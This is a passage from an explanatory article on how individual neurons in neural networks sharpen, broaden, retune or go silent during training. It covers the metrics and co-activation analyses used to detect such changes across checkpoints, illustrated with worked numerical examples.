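# Do neurons change their function during training, and how can activation patterns show it?

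## What would it mean for a neuron to change its function?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

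Much research on how neural networks work looks at what individual neurons respond to. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), for instance, describes neurons in image networks whose activity matches the presence of a tree in the picture, although nobody had taught the networks what a tree is. Researchers usually describe neurons this way after training has finished. But training repeatedly changes the weights that determine what a neuron responds to, so a neuron that ends up responding to trees may have begun by responding to the colour green, or to nothing recognisable. To find out, researchers have to examine the same neuron at several points in training and work out what kind of change, if any, has occurred.

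In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block. OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, has 24 layers with 6,144 such neurons each, or 147,456 in total. In convolutional networks, an older type used for images, researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron. A channel is a filter that slides over the image, and its activation is often averaged over all positions.

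Training starts from random weights. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Each round is called a training step. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* puts the number of small adjustments in the trillions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Each checkpoint is a working network, so a researcher can run the same pictures or sentences through an early one and a late one and compare the activations.

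*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) did this with 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B. The early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the last ones 91,000, so late in training a neuron could take up a new pattern and drop it again between checkpoints. Most models have fewer checkpoints available. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and that a second training run of the same large model is even rarer.

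Researchers compare a neuron's response profile between checkpoints. The profile lists the neuron's average activation on each of a fixed set of stimuli. If the stimuli are dogs, wolves, cats and cars, a neuron with the profile (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) responds weakly to dogs, less to wolves and hardly at all to cats and cars. The profile depends on the stimuli chosen, so a neuron that responds strongly to horses would appear almost inactive on this list.

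### Finding the same neuron again

*Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that matter for rare words, identifies each neuron by its layer and its position in that layer. Training changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so neuron 305 of layer 12 is the same unit at every checkpoint of one run. This makes the neuron easy to follow through training, but its function may still change.

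A neuron's index can't be used to match neurons between separate training runs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. The order of neurons within a layer is therefore arbitrary, and with random starting weights, a dog detector may be at position 305 in one run and position 4,112 in the next.

Researchers have to match neurons across runs by their behaviour instead. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks of the same design from different random weights and recorded every neuron's activations on the same images. They then correlated each neuron in one network with each neuron in the same layer of another to find the best matches. Some neurons had a near-perfect counterpart, but others had only weak matches, with best correlations as low as about 0.3 in the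 first layer. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) includes the same kind of matching among its methods for merging two trained models. Neurons that recur across independently trained models are called Rosetta neurons, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found that larger models have more of them, though they make up a smaller share of all neurons.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that the reordering of neurons that aligns two fully trained networks also aligns their versions from any earlier point in training. If neurons traded places on a large scale during training, we would expect that alignment to break, unless both networks happened to make the same trades. The finding supports following a neuron by its index within a single run, but it concerns whole layers and does not rule out changes in individual neurons.

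### Three senses of "function"

A claim that a neuron has changed its function can refer to what it responds to, to what it passes on, or to what the network loses without it. The arithmetic of an MLP block already separates responding from passing on. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the standard form, with small additive constants left out:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

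Here **x** is the input to the block, a long list of numbers, and **k**ᵢ is the key vector of neuron *i*. The product **x**·**k**ᵢ measures how well the input matches the pattern in the key, and the non-linear function σ turns this product into the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its value vector **v**ᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the activation of a gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can add its value vector in some contexts and subtract it in others.

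Most labels describe what a neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. In the paper's example, a "pets" neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit the first three pictures, and only the other three rule out "animal". Comparing checkpoints by the images that activate a neuron most strongly has the same problem, because a neuron that has widened from dogs to pets may still have only dogs among those images.

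A neuron can write something quite different from what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, neurons that detect a direction and remove it, and neurons that write something else, such as one that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in a language model that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. It helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a list of activating sentences would not have revealed its link to war. In the paper's tests, labels based on activating inputs were better at predicting what triggers a unit but generally worse at predicting its effect on the model's text.

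Researchers measure what a network loses without a neuron by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average and seeing what gets worse. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from an image network hardly changes overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. A neuron that responds strongly to a feature may not be important for detecting it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a well-known "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. The same paper points out that ablation shows what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that was trained with it, and that a network trained without the neuron might have performed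 well.

Recorded activations show only the first of these, the neuron's responses. Finding out what the neuron writes requires looking at the weights or later layers, and finding out what the network loses without it requires an intervention.

### What could happen to a dog neuron

The table gives invented response profiles for a neuron in an image model. The first is from early in training, when the neuron responds weakly to dogs. The others are profiles it might have at a later checkpoint.

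| | Dogs | Wolves | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sharpening | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Broadening | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Retuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Growing stronger | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Falling silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role change alone | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A neuron's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to its preferred stimulus than to others. In sharpening, selectivity rises and the preferred stimulus stays the same. The dog neuron can sharpen by responding more to dogs, by no longer responding to wolves, or both. In broadening, it still prefers dogs but begins to respond to other things as well. In this example those are wolves and cats, which resemble dogs, but the new stimuli don't have to resemble the preferred one.

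Retuning means that the neuron's preferred stimulus changes, here from dogs to cars. The change may look more abrupt than it was. If the neuron began responding to cars as well as dogs and only later stopped responding to dogs, a checkpoint from the middle of that process would show broadening, but a record without that checkpoint would show only a switch.

If a neuron only grows stronger, the numbers in its profile stay in proportion. If they all double, for example, the correlation between the old and new profiles is exactly 1, because correlation ignores scale, which is why Li and colleagues chose it. Whether growing stronger counts as a change of function depends on what one means by function. The neuron responds to the same things as before, but it contributes twice as much to the layers after it, provided its value vector has stayed the same. A neuron that only grows weaker also responds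 to the same things, but contributes less.

Some neurons weaken until they stop activating, and researchers call these dead. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) followed an image network through training and found that the number of inactive neurons jumped early on and very few of them recovered. Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the sample, though, because a neuron that is inactive on one sample may activate on another. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead for a training step if it was never active on the roughly one million tokens (words or pieces of words) in that step. With the pressure towards sparse activity that the paper recommends, more than 30% of neurons met this criterion. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found layers in a 66-billion-parameter model where over 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection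 of text, but noted that some of them might respond to patterns too rare to appear in it.

Role change is the hardest to see. The neuron's effect on later computation changes, whether or not its responses do. In the last row of the table, the dog neuron's profile is the same as at the start, but the neuron might now push against the answer "cat" instead of towards the answer "animal". Its value vector may have changed, or later layers may have begun to use the same signal differently. An experiment by Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, suggests that a neuron's reading side and its output vector can change separately. Partway through training, they reassigned neurons' output vectors to other neurons in the same block and let training continue. The output vectors changed to fit their new neurons, while the reading side stayed as it was. Because the reassignment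 was artificial, the experiment does not show how often a neuron's output changes on its own in ordinary training.

Unlike the dog neuron, many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as dogs and cars. One common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. A tiny change in responses can switch such a neuron's preferred stimulus. If its response to dogs falls from 0.50 to 0.48 while its response to cars rises from 0.48 to 0.50, it has retuned under the definition, even though its responses have barely changed.

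A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. Each neuron's activation is one coordinate of this space, and a direction is any weighted mixture of neurons, so a "dog" feature may be spread over hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. One of them could stop responding to dogs while the feature persisted. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the exact nature of features a hotly debated topic. Neurons are at least not an arbitrary choice of direction. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, points out that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons the natural axes of the MLP, whereas the residual stream could be rotated without changing what the network does.

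### When a label goes out of date

People reuse what they learn about a network, but a label given to a neuron at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next. Wilam's study of OpenCoder tested this directly. For each of 14 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, it identified the carrier set, the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to the construct at a given checkpoint. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the model's loss, its measure of prediction error, by a median of 0.40 nats (the unit of that loss) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the carriers identified after 84 billion of the roughly two trillion training tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more than a random set, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 14% of the old carriers were still in the current set, so anyone relying on the old list would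 have been looking mostly at the wrong neurons. The comparison covers a single model and nobody has replicated it, so a small remaining effect from the old carriers is still possible.

Something similar happens to probes, small classifiers that read a direction in a model's activations and can serve as safety monitors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes and then updated the models. Accuracy dropped markedly in about 43% of test cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, and in about 2% after quantization, which only stores the weights less precisely. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. These probes read directions, not single neurons, but the risk for the user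 is much the same.

Later stages of training don't always change a network this much. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons by importance in two models, OLMoE and Instella, whose layers send each token to a few of many MLP blocks. Across the stages after pretraining, the rankings before and after a stage had a median correlation above 0.99. The rankings changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, where the median correlations were 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella. But a neuron can keep its rank while its responses change, so these results support reusing an old list of important neurons more than they support trusting old labels for what those neurons do.

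## How can a neuron's responses show whether it sharpened or switched?

A response profile from a single checkpoint shows how selective a neuron is at that point in training, but not whether it preferred something else earlier. To tell sharpening from retuning, researchers therefore need to measure both how selective the neuron is at each checkpoint and how similar its response profiles are across checkpoints.

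### Recording the profiles

The stimuli must stay the same from checkpoint to checkpoint, or a change in the stimuli could look like a change in the neuron. They should also isolate the concept of interest, which is harder. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes two common ways of choosing stimuli for language models. Hand-written templates fix every detail of the prompt, so the result may hold only for prompts with those details. Passages of real text don't control for what appears alongside the concept, so a neuron that seems to respond to `for` loops may really respond to something that often appears near them.

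Wilam generates the prompts instead. Each prompt contains the Python construct under study, and a program samples everything around it (variable names, nesting, length, neighbouring constructs) at the rates found in about 253,000 files of public Python code. Another set of prompts uses the same word outside its role, such as "for" in a comment instead of a loop. Subtracting a neuron's average activation on these prompts from its average on the real loops removes the word's own contribution.

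Wilam then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. A raw difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation varies by tenths and negligible for one whose activation varies by tens. After the division, a value of 2 means the neuron's response to the construct exceeds its response to the word alone by twice its usual spread. But the spread changes during training, so Wilam also keeps the raw differences to record the size of the response.

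Wilam's "concept profile" lists every neuron's response to one construct, whereas a response profile lists one neuron's responses to every stimulus. In a table with a row for each construct and a column for each neuron, a concept profile is a row and a response profile is a column. Finding out what happened to a particular neuron requires reading its column, because a neuron can drop out of the strongest 5% in a row when other neurons overtake it, even if its own responses haven't changed.

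### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to only one class. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) calculated the index for every channel in the main blocks of an image network after every epoch (one pass through the training images). They added one millionth to the denominator because a dead neuron would otherwise make it zero.

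The index assumes that activations are never negative. This is true in many image networks, because their non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. But the gated neurons in many language models can have negative activations. A neuron with average activations of 2, −1, −1 and −1 would score 3, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. Standardised activations cause the same problem, since they are negative whenever a neuron responds less than its average.

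A neuron with a low index can still be informative. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. They also compared networks with and without batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. Neurons in the networks with batch normalization were less selective but had higher mutual information with the class, meaning their activations revealed more about which class a picture belonged to.

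The index can also fail to reveal broadening when there are many classes. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 10 on dogs and 0 on each of 999 other classes, so its index is 1. If its average activation on wolves later rises to 9, the index falls only to 0.998, because the average over the other classes still includes 998 zeros.

Entropy shows this change much more clearly. To calculate it, one divides each of the neuron's responses by their total, so that they become shares *p* that add up to 1, and then computes

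$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

where *d* runs over the stimuli. Low entropy means that a few stimuli account for most of the response. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, the dog neuron's entropy rises from 0 to almost exactly 1 bit when it begins to respond to wolves, about what one would expect of a neuron that divides its response equally between two classes.

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to the 32,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and call it token entropy. In most layers of their models, only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, can be active. Their "neurons" are entries in this list, not MLP units, but the calculation works for either if the activations are not negative. As printed, their formula adds up a neuron's activations on each token and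 divides every sum by the length of the whole corpus. A common token therefore gets a larger share than a rare one that activates the neuron just as strongly. Dividing each sum by the number of times that token occurs would avoid this.

Token entropy treats "dog" and "dogs" as no more alike than "dog" and "tax", so Takahashi and colleagues add a semantic entropy. They take the tokens that activate a neuron strongly, calculate how similar each pair is in the model's own word vectors, sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity and compute the entropy of that distribution. They interpret a low value as a sign that the tokens are related in meaning. But the value would also be low if the tokens were all equally unrelated, because the formula measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are.

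A third version of entropy measures how often a neuron is active, regardless of how strongly. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) estimates the probability that a neuron's activation exceeds zero on text in each language, normalizes these probabilities to sum to one, and computes their entropy. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score. The score doesn't change if a neuron that is already active on every French and German sentence doubles its activation on the French ones. A neuron that is active on only three French words also has very low entropy, even though it does hardly anything. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore selects only neurons that are also active often enough in at least one language.

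### Three neurons with the same beginning

Suppose three neurons all have average activations of 5, 3, 3 and 1 on four stimuli at an early checkpoint. By a later checkpoint, neuron A has sharpened, neuron B has retuned and neuron C has broadened. To compare the early and late profiles, we can use the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_s (x_s-\bar{x})(y_s-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_s (x_s-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (y_s-\bar{y})^2}}$$

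Here *x* is the early profile, *y* is the late one, *s* runs over the stimuli, and the bars mark each profile's average. The early profile averages 3, so subtracting the average gives (2, 0, 0, −2). Neuron A's late profile also averages 3 and becomes (6, −2, −2, −2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 12 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 16. The denominator is √8 × √48, or about 19.6, so the correlation is 0.82.

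| | Profile | Selectivity | Entropy (bits) | Correlation with early profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | (5, 3, 3, 1) | 0.36 | 1.825 | |
| A, sharpened | (9, 1, 1, 1) | 0.80 | 1.208 | +0.82 |
| B, retuned | (1, 1, 1, 9) | 0.80 | 1.208 | −0.82 |
| C, broadened | (5, 5, 5, 1) | 0.15 | 1.823 | +0.82 |

The selectivity index can't distinguish A from B, because both neurons now respond mainly to one stimulus and the index doesn't depend on which one. The correlation does distinguish them, but it is the same for A and C, because both still respond more to the first stimulus than to the last. Distinguishing all three neurons therefore takes both measures. A became more selective and kept a similar response profile, B became more selective but its profile changed greatly, and C became less selective but kept a similar profile.

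Entropy would be a poor substitute for the index here, because it barely changes when C broadens. C's response is more even across the first three stimuli, which raises the entropy, but the fourth stimulus now has a smaller share of the total, which lowers it by almost the same amount. In the example with 1,000 classes, the index was the measure that hardly changed. Neither measure is reliable on its own, so it makes sense to report both and look at some of the profiles directly.

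The correlations in the table also depend on the number of stimuli. B's correlation is strongly negative because its new preferred stimulus was the one it had responded to least. If a neuron responds to one class out of 1,000 and switches completely to another, the correlation between its old and new profiles is about −0.001, because both profiles are zero for almost every class. With only four classes, the same switch gives −0.33, so no fixed correlation threshold can show that a neuron has retuned. Measurement noise also lowers correlations, so a low correlation needs to be compared with the correlation between two measurements of the same checkpoint.

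### What selectivity and correlation leave out

Studies of training often report average selectivity over a whole layer or block of layers. This average shows when the layer or block as a whole becomes more or less selective, but it can't show retuning. If a dog neuron and a car neuron with equal selectivity traded preferences during training, the selectivity of each would be the same as before, and so would the average. The average can also hide sharpening in some neurons when others broaden. Ranadive and colleagues calculated the index for each channel but plotted how its average in each block of layers changed over training. Takahashi and colleagues likewise plotted average entropies for two layers across checkpoints, although they also followed a single entry of the hidden state that comes to respond to the word "work". *IRIS* examines whether units in a vision transformer become more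 selective for the orientation of lines, and also reports its results by layer.

Other summary scores have the same weakness. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) measured how well activations from successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, predict recordings of human brain activity. The accuracy of these predictions changed little between two phases of training, although the activations differed considerably.

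Multiplying every response by the same factor changes neither the correlation nor the selectivity index, because the factor cancels out of both formulas. Detecting that a neuron has grown stronger therefore requires recording its average activation as well. Adding the same amount to every response also leaves the correlation at 1, but it lowers selectivity. For example, adding 10 to the early profile gives (15, 13, 13, 11) and reduces selectivity from 0.36 to 0.10. The neuron now responds strongly to everything, but the order of its preferences and the gaps between them haven't changed.

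Cosine similarity uses the same formula as correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, makes this distinction. Like correlation, cosine similarity stays the same when all responses double, but unlike correlation, it can change when a constant is added to them. For example, it is 0.95 between (5, 3, 3, 1) and (15, 13, 13, 11), which differ by a constant of 10. For the three neurons in the table, it is 0.86 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.97 for C. B still stands out, but its value is positive because cosine similarity can't be negative when all activations are zero or higher.

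A high baseline can make cosine similarity misleading. If we add 10 to every response in B's early and late profiles, their cosine similarity rises from 0.33 to 0.94, even though B has switched its preference just as completely. The correlation remains −0.82. Cosine similarity is more useful when zero has a clear meaning. In Wilam's concept profiles, zero means that a neuron responds to the construct no more than to the word alone. *Representational drift in a code model* uses cosine similarity to compare whole concept profiles between checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't depend on the cutoff for the strongest 5% of neurons.

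None of these scores shows which stimulus the neuron prefers. Suppose the early profile changes from (5, 3, 3, 1) to (5, 6, 3, 1). The second stimulus has overtaken the first, so by definition the neuron has retuned. But selectivity is 0.33, hardly changed, and the correlation is 0.74, not much lower than for A and C. Someone who looked only at those two numbers would conclude that little had happened, whereas recording the preferred stimulus at every checkpoint would reveal the switch.

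However, the preferred stimulus alone is an unreliable measure, since a tiny change can switch it in a neuron like C that responds equally to several stimuli. It helps to also record how much more strongly the neuron responds to its preferred stimulus than to the next one, and how strongly it still responds to its original preferred stimulus. In the example of (5, 6, 3, 1), the preferred stimulus has changed, but the response to the original one hasn't fallen at all. The neuron has gained a response to something new, which looks more like broadening than like a clean switch.

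The measured change also depends on which checkpoints are compared. If a neuron changes slowly, its profile may correlate strongly between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints but hardly at all between the first and the last. Comparing all pairs shows whether the neuron changed gradually or within one interval, and whether it later returned to an earlier profile. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, a larger change between two of them may only reflect more training steps. Wilam therefore compares pairs that are roughly the same number of steps apart.

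Averages over categories can also hide a change within a category. A neuron that switches from poodles to greyhounds keeps the same average response to "dogs" if the two responses are equally strong and the set contains equal numbers of each. Correlating activations input by input avoids this problem. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) does this over five million tokens, but it compares neurons across five separately trained models rather than comparing the same neuron at different points in training. The paper calls a neuron universal if its correlation with a counterpart in another model is sufficiently higher than a random baseline, then checks whether the neuron is still universal at later checkpoints. A neuron could pass at two checkpoints even if what it responds to had changed, because it only needs a close counterpart at each one.

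### Chosen stimuli or strongest examples?

Another way to follow a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly at each checkpoint and see what they have in common. This needs no list of categories, so it can reveal a preference that nobody thought to test for. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, made this systematic with a method called ConceptEvo. They gave each image a position in a shared space, where images that activate the same neurons lie close together. A neuron's position at each epoch is the average position of the images that activate it most strongly, and its movement through the space shows how its concept changes. One neuron moved from the eyes of furry animals to human necks. The network used necks to recognise bow ties, because most of the bow-tie pictures showed a person wearing one.

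An average position can't fully distinguish retuning from broadening, though. Park and colleagues note that a polysemantic neuron ends up between the concepts it responds to. A neuron that begins to respond to cars as well as dogs would therefore move towards cars, but so would one that was switching from dogs to a concept between the two.

Lists of the strongest examples also depend heavily on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual entries of the final hidden state of BERT, an older language model. For entry 221, the strongest examples from Quora questions suggested song titles and their meaning, those from Wikipedia suggested historical events or dates, and those from novels suggested something else. Across four datasets, the 25 entries they examined had an average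 of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The model was the same throughout, so anyone who used different text at two checkpoints could mistake such differences for retuning.

Even with a fixed dataset, the images that activate a neuron most strongly may be a poor guide to the rest of its responses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network AlexNet that looked like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarchs, and its selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the set, and 72 others didn't activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else, though with about 580 other images for every monarch, even a small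 fraction of them would outnumber the monarchs. The top 60 images would look much the same whether the neuron responded to 5% of monarchs or nearly all of them, so a change from one to the other during training could go unnoticed. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) calculates a class selectivity index from the labels of the strongest images alone, so that index would miss the same change.

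A neuron may also activate strongly for one kind of input and moderately for another. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model whose strongest activations consistently come from images of a tennis ball. Images that activate it moderately show the green surface and white lines of a tennis court, often without a ball. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a language model, where one neuron responded to text about science and technology near the middle of its activation range and to a mixture of technology and business near the upper end. So if a neuron has widened from dogs to pets, its strongest examples may stay the same, with the new responses in the middle of its range.

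A profile over chosen stimuli includes weak and moderate responses and uses the same stimuli at every checkpoint. But the stimuli may omit a category the neuron responds to, so a dog neuron that switched to horses could seem to have gone silent. The neuron's strongest examples can show which categories are missing. A researcher can then add horses and run the extended set through all the saved checkpoints again. Adding examples from the middle of each neuron's range would also include responses too weak to appear among the strongest examples.

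## What do changes in which neurons fire together add?

Selectivity and profile correlations compare a neuron with itself earlier in training. A researcher can also look at which other neurons are active on the same inputs. If a neuron fires with dog neurons early in training and with car neurons later, it has probably switched from dogs to cars. This comparison doesn't require a list of categories, and it can show whether neurons work in groups, which a single neuron's profile can't.

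### The co-activation matrix

To build a co-activation matrix, a researcher runs a fixed set of inputs through a checkpoint, records every neuron's activation on every input and correlates each neuron with every other one. The entry for neurons *i* and *j* at checkpoint *t* is

$$C^{(t)}_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_s\!\left(a^{(t)}_i(s),\; a^{(t)}_j(s)\right)$$

where *a* is a neuron's activation on input *s* and corr is the Pearson correlation over all inputs. An entry near +1 means that the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, and an entry near −1 means that one is high where the other is low. Row *i* of the matrix lists neuron *i*'s correlations with all the others.

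The matrix grows quickly with the number of neurons. One layer of OpenCoder, with 6,144 neurons, has about 18.9 million pairs, and the whole model has about 10.9 billion. Researchers therefore often study a single layer or a selected group of neurons.

The correlations are computed over individual pictures or words, so they can reveal changes that category averages hide. The neuron that switched from poodles to greyhounds kept its average response to dogs, but it would no longer fire together with other poodle neurons. As with response profiles, the inputs have to stay the same. If all the recipes in a collection of text are in French, a neuron for French and a neuron for cooking will seem closely related, and adding English recipes will lower the correlation even if neither neuron has changed.

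### Two neurons that stay the same

In the earlier example, neurons A, B and C all started with the profile (5, 3, 3, 1), and then A sharpened, B retuned and C broadened. Suppose the layer also contains two neurons that never change, P with the profile (5, 3, 3, 1) and Q with the profile (1, 3, 3, 5). At the early checkpoint A, B and C each have a correlation of +1 with P and −1 with Q. At the late checkpoint the matrix is:

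| | A | B | C | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sharpened | 1 | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| B, retuned | −0.33 | 1 | −1 | −0.82 | +0.82 |
| C, broadened | +0.33 | −1 | 1 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| P, unchanged | +0.82 | −0.82 | +0.82 | 1 | −1 |
| Q, unchanged | −0.82 | +0.82 | −0.82 | −1 | 1 |

B used to fire with P and now fires with Q, so even someone who doesn't know what the four stimuli are can tell that it has retuned. But A's correlations with P and Q are identical to C's, so these correlations can't distinguish sharpening from broadening. The correlation between A and C has fallen from 1 to 0.33, which shows that their responses have become less similar but not which neuron became more selective. Determining that still requires their response profiles.

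*Emergent Specialization* groups neurons by the distance 1 − |*r*|, which ignores the sign of the correlation and so treats −0.82 the same as +0.82. That is reasonable for finding neurons that depend on the same information, but it would hide B's switch, because P and Q are at distance zero from each other and B ends up as close to P as A and C do.

### Comparing the matrix between checkpoints

One way to compare two checkpoints is to correlate a neuron's row at the first with its row at the second, leaving out its correlation with itself. A high value means the neuron has kept roughly the same pattern of correlations with other neurons. This method uses every pair, but in a large layer most pairs may be nearly uncorrelated, and small random differences among them can lower the value.

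Another method is to list a neuron's closest partners, for example the ten neurons most correlated with it, and count how many are still on the list later. Almost no overlap would occur by chance, since two random lists of ten from a layer of 6,144 neurons would share 0.016 neurons on average. The list is also easy to interpret, because a researcher can look up what the old and new partners respond to. But a negligible change in correlation can move a partner from tenth place to eleventh and so off the list, just as a negligible change can drop a neuron from a carrier set.

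The third approach divides the neurons into groups at each checkpoint and follows the groups. Researchers treat the neurons as points in a network, with a link between two points as strong as their correlation, and look for the division with the highest modularity:

$$\text{modularity} = \sum_{\text{groups}}\left[\frac{W}{m}-\left(\frac{K}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

For each group, *W* is the total strength of the links between its members, and *K* is the sum of each member's total link strength, including links to neurons outside the group. *m* is the total strength of all links in the network. The formula measures how much stronger the links within groups are than expected if the same neurons' links were distributed at random. The common Louvain algorithm moves neurons between groups as long as this raises the score, then treats each group as a single point and repeats.

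If we keep only the positive correlations in the example, the early checkpoint has one group of A, B, C and P, with Q on its own. The late checkpoint has a group of A, C and P and a group of B and Q. The algorithm numbers its groups arbitrarily, so a researcher has to match them between checkpoints by their members. The old group of four shares three members with the new group of three and only one with the new pair, so the group of three is clearly the better match, and B is the neuron that changed groups.

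Louvain picks the best division it can find, so it usually finds some modularity even among unrelated neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) describes a careful version of the method. It correlates activations over 1,000 contexts, removes links with correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, runs Louvain 100 times from different random starts and keeps the best division. It then repeats this for 100 random groups of neurons of equal size. If the contexts are independent, two unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about ±0.03, so the cutoff removes most chance links.

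### Where the matrix misleads

Neurons that change together keep their correlations. If all five neurons in the example swapped their responses to the first and last stimuli, the matrix would stay the same, although P and Q would each have retuned. In OpenCoder, Wilam found that neurons move together only about 1.5 times as much as independent neurons would, which suggests that large groups rarely switch together there.

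The opposite error, in which an unchanged neuron seems to have changed because its partners did, is probably more common. P's profile is identical at both checkpoints, but the correlation between its early and late rows is only 0.64. That is between the correlations for A (0.76) and C (0.49), which both did change. B stands out at −0.94. In a layer with thousands of neurons, one partner's switch would barely affect a row, but many partners may change at once during training.

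A researcher can solve both problems by correlating a neuron's late activations with the *early* activations of the other neurons, which is possible because the inputs are the same at both checkpoints. P's row then stays the same, because neither P nor the reference activations have changed, while B still switches from P to Q. If P and Q swapped profiles, P's late activations would match Q's early ones, so the swap would also be visible. This comparison doesn't show which neurons fire together at the late checkpoint, so it supplements the ordinary matrix instead of replacing it.

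### Do groups settle before their members?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* that a network first forms groups of neurons with a common purpose and later works out the details within each group. They trained two language models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. One was a Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model in which some layers consist of separate MLP blocks called experts, and each token goes to only one of them. The other was T5, an ordinary transformer. They used an earlier method, based on correlations between neurons, to divide T5's neurons into expert-sized groups without changing the model.

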